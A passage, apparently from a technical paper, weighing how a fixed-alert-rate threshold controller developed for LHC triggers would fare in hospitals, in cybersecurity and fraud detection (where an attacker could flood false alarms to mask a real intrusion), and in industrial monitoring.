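A fixed alert rate is harder to justify in a hospital, however. At the LHC, almost all accepted events are background, so a change in the rate gives almost no information about the signal, and the controller can safely cancel it. In a hospital, a rise in alerts may mean that more patients are in danger. If staff can handle 20 alerts a night and an outbreak produces 25 real emergencies, the hospital needs more staff that night, because a controller that raises the threshold to enforce the limit will hide at least five of the emergencies.

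In cybersecurity and fraud detection, an opponent can also exploit the controller. Suppose a security team handles 100 alerts a day. An attacker who triggers 300 false alarms could cause the controller to raise the threshold above the score of a real intrusion, which would then produce no alert. Proton collisions do not change in response to the trigger, so tests on collision data cannot show how the method would perform under such an attack.

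Industrial monitoring may be the closest match, because sensors drift and machines age without anyone trying to deceive the system. But a rising alert rate can also be the first sign of a fault, so a controller would need a way to tell harmless drift from a real change, such as a separate measurement that plays the role of pileup at the LHC.
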